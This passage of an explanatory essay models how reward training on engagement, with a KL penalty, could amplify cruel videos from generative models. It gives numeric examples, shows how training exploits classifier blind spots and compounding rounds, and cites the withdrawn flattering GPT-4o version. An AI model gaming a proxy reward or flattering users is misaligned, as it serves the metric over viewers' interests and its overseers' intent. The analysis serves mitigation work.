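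Very small teams can also train models on real social media reactions. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) describe a language model that two people trained to write posts for the social network Bluesky. They scored past posts by their reposts, replies and likes, subtracted each author's usual score, and rewarded the model for writing something close in meaning to a successful post. They acknowledge that high engagement might reflect controversy or manipulation as well as quality. The reward depends on the single best match among past posts, so it in effect trains the model to find a successful post and imitate it.

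The missing experiment could follow the plan of the proposed test with cat stories, using an open video generator and a reward model trained on watch times from a short-video platform. Until someone runs it, the mathematics of reward training is the best available guide to the likely result.

### What the formula predicts

Suppose a generator originally produces each possible video $y$ with probability $p_0(y)$, and a reward model gives that video a score $r(y)$. Training with a KL penalty of strength $b$ looks for new probabilities $p(y)$ that make this quantity as large as possible:

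$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)\;-\;b\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour, and $b$ sets the price of moving. At the best solution, shifting a little probability from one video to another can't improve the total, which means that $r(y)-b\log\big(p(y)/p_0(y)\big)$ must be the same for every video. Solving for $p(y)$ gives

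$$p(y)=\frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/b}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, training multiplies each video's original probability by $e^{r/b}$ and then rescales.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 videos are cruel and that cruel videos earn one unit more reward than the rest. If $b$ is 0.5, the multiplier is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. The 10 cruel videos then count as 74 against the 990 others and make up 7% of the output. If $b$ is 0.2, the multiplier is $e^{5}$, or about 148, so the 10 videos count as 1,484 and make up 60% of the output.

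A filter helps less than one might expect. Suppose it catches nine of the ten cruel videos and training eliminates those. The one disguised well enough to pass still counts as 148 against 990 when $b$ is 0.2.

| KL penalty $b$ | Multiplier | Cruel share, no filter | Cruel share, filter that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% | 13% |
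| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 96% |

In the reward models behind AdLlama and AgenticGen, a video that scores one unit higher than another should win 73% of their head-to-head comparisons. A one-unit lead would be a very large advantage for cruelty. By the earlier estimate from Upworthy's tests, a headline with one extra negative word would beat an otherwise equal rival about 55% of the time. This corresponds to a lead of 0.2 units, which at $b=0.2$ would raise a 1% share to only 2.7%.

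Pairwise training can exaggerate small advantages, though, because each pair records only which video won, not by how much. If cruel videos narrowly beat their rivals in 90% of comparisons, the reward model would learn to score them 2.2 units higher. Even with $b$ at 0.5, that gap would raise cruel videos from 1% of the output to 45%. A tiny difference in clicks decides the winner more reliably when more people see each video.

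The share of cruel videos also depends on what else earns reward. Suppose another 1% of videos are unusually funny and earn 1.2 units. At $b=0.2$, funny videos make up 62% of the output and cruel ones 23%. At $b=0.05$, funny videos make up almost all of the output and cruel ones less than 2%. A weak KL penalty is therefore dangerous mainly when cruelty is close to the best way of getting attention, and nobody has shown that it is for video.

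These shares describe the ideal result of training, and real training usually stops short of it. Nor can anyone look up $b$ for a commercial system and use it to find the share. Bu and colleagues, for example, give a KL strength of 0.001 for their final stage, but they rescale the rewards within each group of attempts, so that number isn't comparable with the $b$ in the table.

### A trained generator compared with a content farm

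This formula, like the one for producers who copy successful videos, multiplies the odds of a cruel video by a fixed factor. With a copying advantage of 1.2, producers would need about 27 rounds to raise the odds as much as one training run does at $b=0.2$.

Training is also much faster than posting. Under the procedure that Chen and colleagues describe, their system generated and compared two pictures for each of 32,000 products, five times over, for a total of 320,000 pictures in about 20 hours. A maker of AI slop who produced 50 videos a week would need more than 120 years to make that many.

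Nobody has to look at those attempts. A producer who copies a clip of a crying kitten has to see it first, and some producers will decide to make something else, but automated training includes no such decision. The advertising systems do involve people after the ads are generated. Meta's advertisers must select each new version of an ad before it runs, and JD.com had professionals screen the pictures in its main live test. But a person could not approve every video in a feed that made a new one for each viewer.

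A tendency toward cruelty in a generator's weights would reach every user, and closing accounts would not remove it. But a company can fix one model more easily than anyone can stop hundreds of anonymous content farms. It can withdraw a version within days of finding the problem, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Safety training is the most important of several factors that make a commercial generator less likely to produce cruel videos. It makes them rare before any training for engagement begins. If they start at 0.01% instead of 1%, the same training at $b=0.2$ raises them to only 1.5%. Because the formula multiplies each video's starting probability, a video that the model could never produce stays impossible. But this protection can weaken, as it did within a few rounds when Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated ratings.

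Advertisers have a reason for restraint. A shampoo company wants clicks, but it doesn't want people to associate its shampoo with a beaten child. A charity appeal might be an exception. Liability is another reason for restraint, because a company that trains a model on engagement is much easier to find than a content farm in another country, and it keeps records of what it rewarded.

Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025), who work at Pinterest, list the opposite problem, "sanitization", among the possible harms in *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*. They say it may arise when users' input doesn't match the designer's aims or the generative model's tendencies. For instance, a cautious generator might give a happy ending to someone who asked for a sad story about a dead pet. A developer who treated every story that makes people cry as a failure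 would make the generator useless for much serious storytelling.

### Rewarding satisfaction as well as clicks

Platforms already survey viewers to improve their rankings, and a developer could use the answers as a reward. Suppose cruel videos lead by one unit on engagement but trail by half a unit on satisfaction. If the developer weights the two equally, cruel videos still lead by a quarter of a unit, and at $b=0.2$ their share rises from 1% to 3.4%. The developer would have to give satisfaction two thirds of the weight to cancel the lead.

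The TikTok experiment suggests that rewards can be mixed with little loss. Bu and colleagues trained a second reward model on human judgments of quality, partly to catch clickbait, and compared three versions of their planner. The table shows how often each version's videos beat those from the planner before this training, as scored by the two reward models.

| Reward used in training | Wins on predicted clicks | Wins on human quality standards |
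|---|---|---|
| Clicks only | 61.0% | 51.7% |
| Quality only | 50.8% | 60.2% |
| Both | 60.5% | 55.9% |

Adding the quality reward lowered the click result by only half a percentage point. The same models were used for training and evaluation, so real viewers might have seen less improvement. The quality standards had little to do with cruelty. They covered things like logical coherence and fidelity to the product, and one of them was the ability to grab attention.

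Even a reward that measured satisfaction well would not remove the cruelty that viewers approve of. If a developer wants less of it, someone has to set a stricter standard than the viewers' own, because viewers' answers can't provide that signal.

### Penalties for cruelty

A developer can make that decision explicit by subtracting points whenever a classifier detects cruelty. Which kinds of cruelty the classifier misses then matters more than its average accuracy. If it has a 90% chance of catching each cruel video, and each detection subtracts two units, the average reward for cruelty is $1-0.9\times2=-0.8$ units, and cruelty nearly disappears at $b=0.2$. But if the classifier always catches nine kinds of cruelty and always misses the tenth, the tenth keeps its full reward and grows to 13% of the output, as in the example with the filter.

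Real classifiers make both kinds of error, and training exploits the consistent ones. A classifier that recognizes abuse when the victim is human might miss it every time when the victim is a strawberry. To stop cruelty from growing at $b=0.2$, the filter would have to catch more than 99.3% of it. No developer can count on that, so people would need to review what the trained model produces, add the kinds of abuse the classifier missed to its training data, and repeat.

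The JD.com result is encouraging because it suggests that a constraint need not reduce engagement. With the added term for matching the product, click rates in the live test rose by 7.4% over the untrained system, compared with 5.7% without it. Apparently some of what the reward model had favoured did not attract real shoppers. A penalty for cruelty might also leave engagement intact if cruelty raises the reward model's scores without attracting real viewers. If cruel videos do hold viewers' attention, the penalty will reduce engagement, and the company will be under pressure to weaken it.

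### Stronger KL penalties and slower feedback

Raising $b$ from 0.2 to 0.5 would cut the cruel share in the example from 60% to 7%. A KL penalty is attractive mainly because it does this without anyone having to define or recognize cruelty. But it holds back everything else to the same degree. If 1% of videos had an especially good joke, and jokes earned the same reward, the share of those videos would also stop at 7%. A company that trains on engagement to get more of it will be tempted to set $b$ as low as it can without ruining the pictures.

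The penalty also depends on which model the developer measures the distance from. If each round of training starts from the latest model and measures the distance from that model, the multipliers compound. With $b$ at 0.5, cruelty would go from 1% to 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three. If the developer always measures the distance from the first model, and the rewards don't change, cruelty stays at 7% after any number of rounds.

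Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama once, on old data from ads that people had written. They suggest feeding the results of AI-written ads back into training, which would let the model pick up new trends and discover some of its own. A video generator trained this way might follow or start a trend for videos of collapsing bridges, so learning from live feedback needs limits.

A pause between rounds would let the developer compare each new version with the first one on the same prompts. If the share of cruel videos rose from 1% to 7%, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 70 instead of 10, an increase that is hard to miss. If the generator adapts to individual users, the developer would also need to test it with many different viewing histories.
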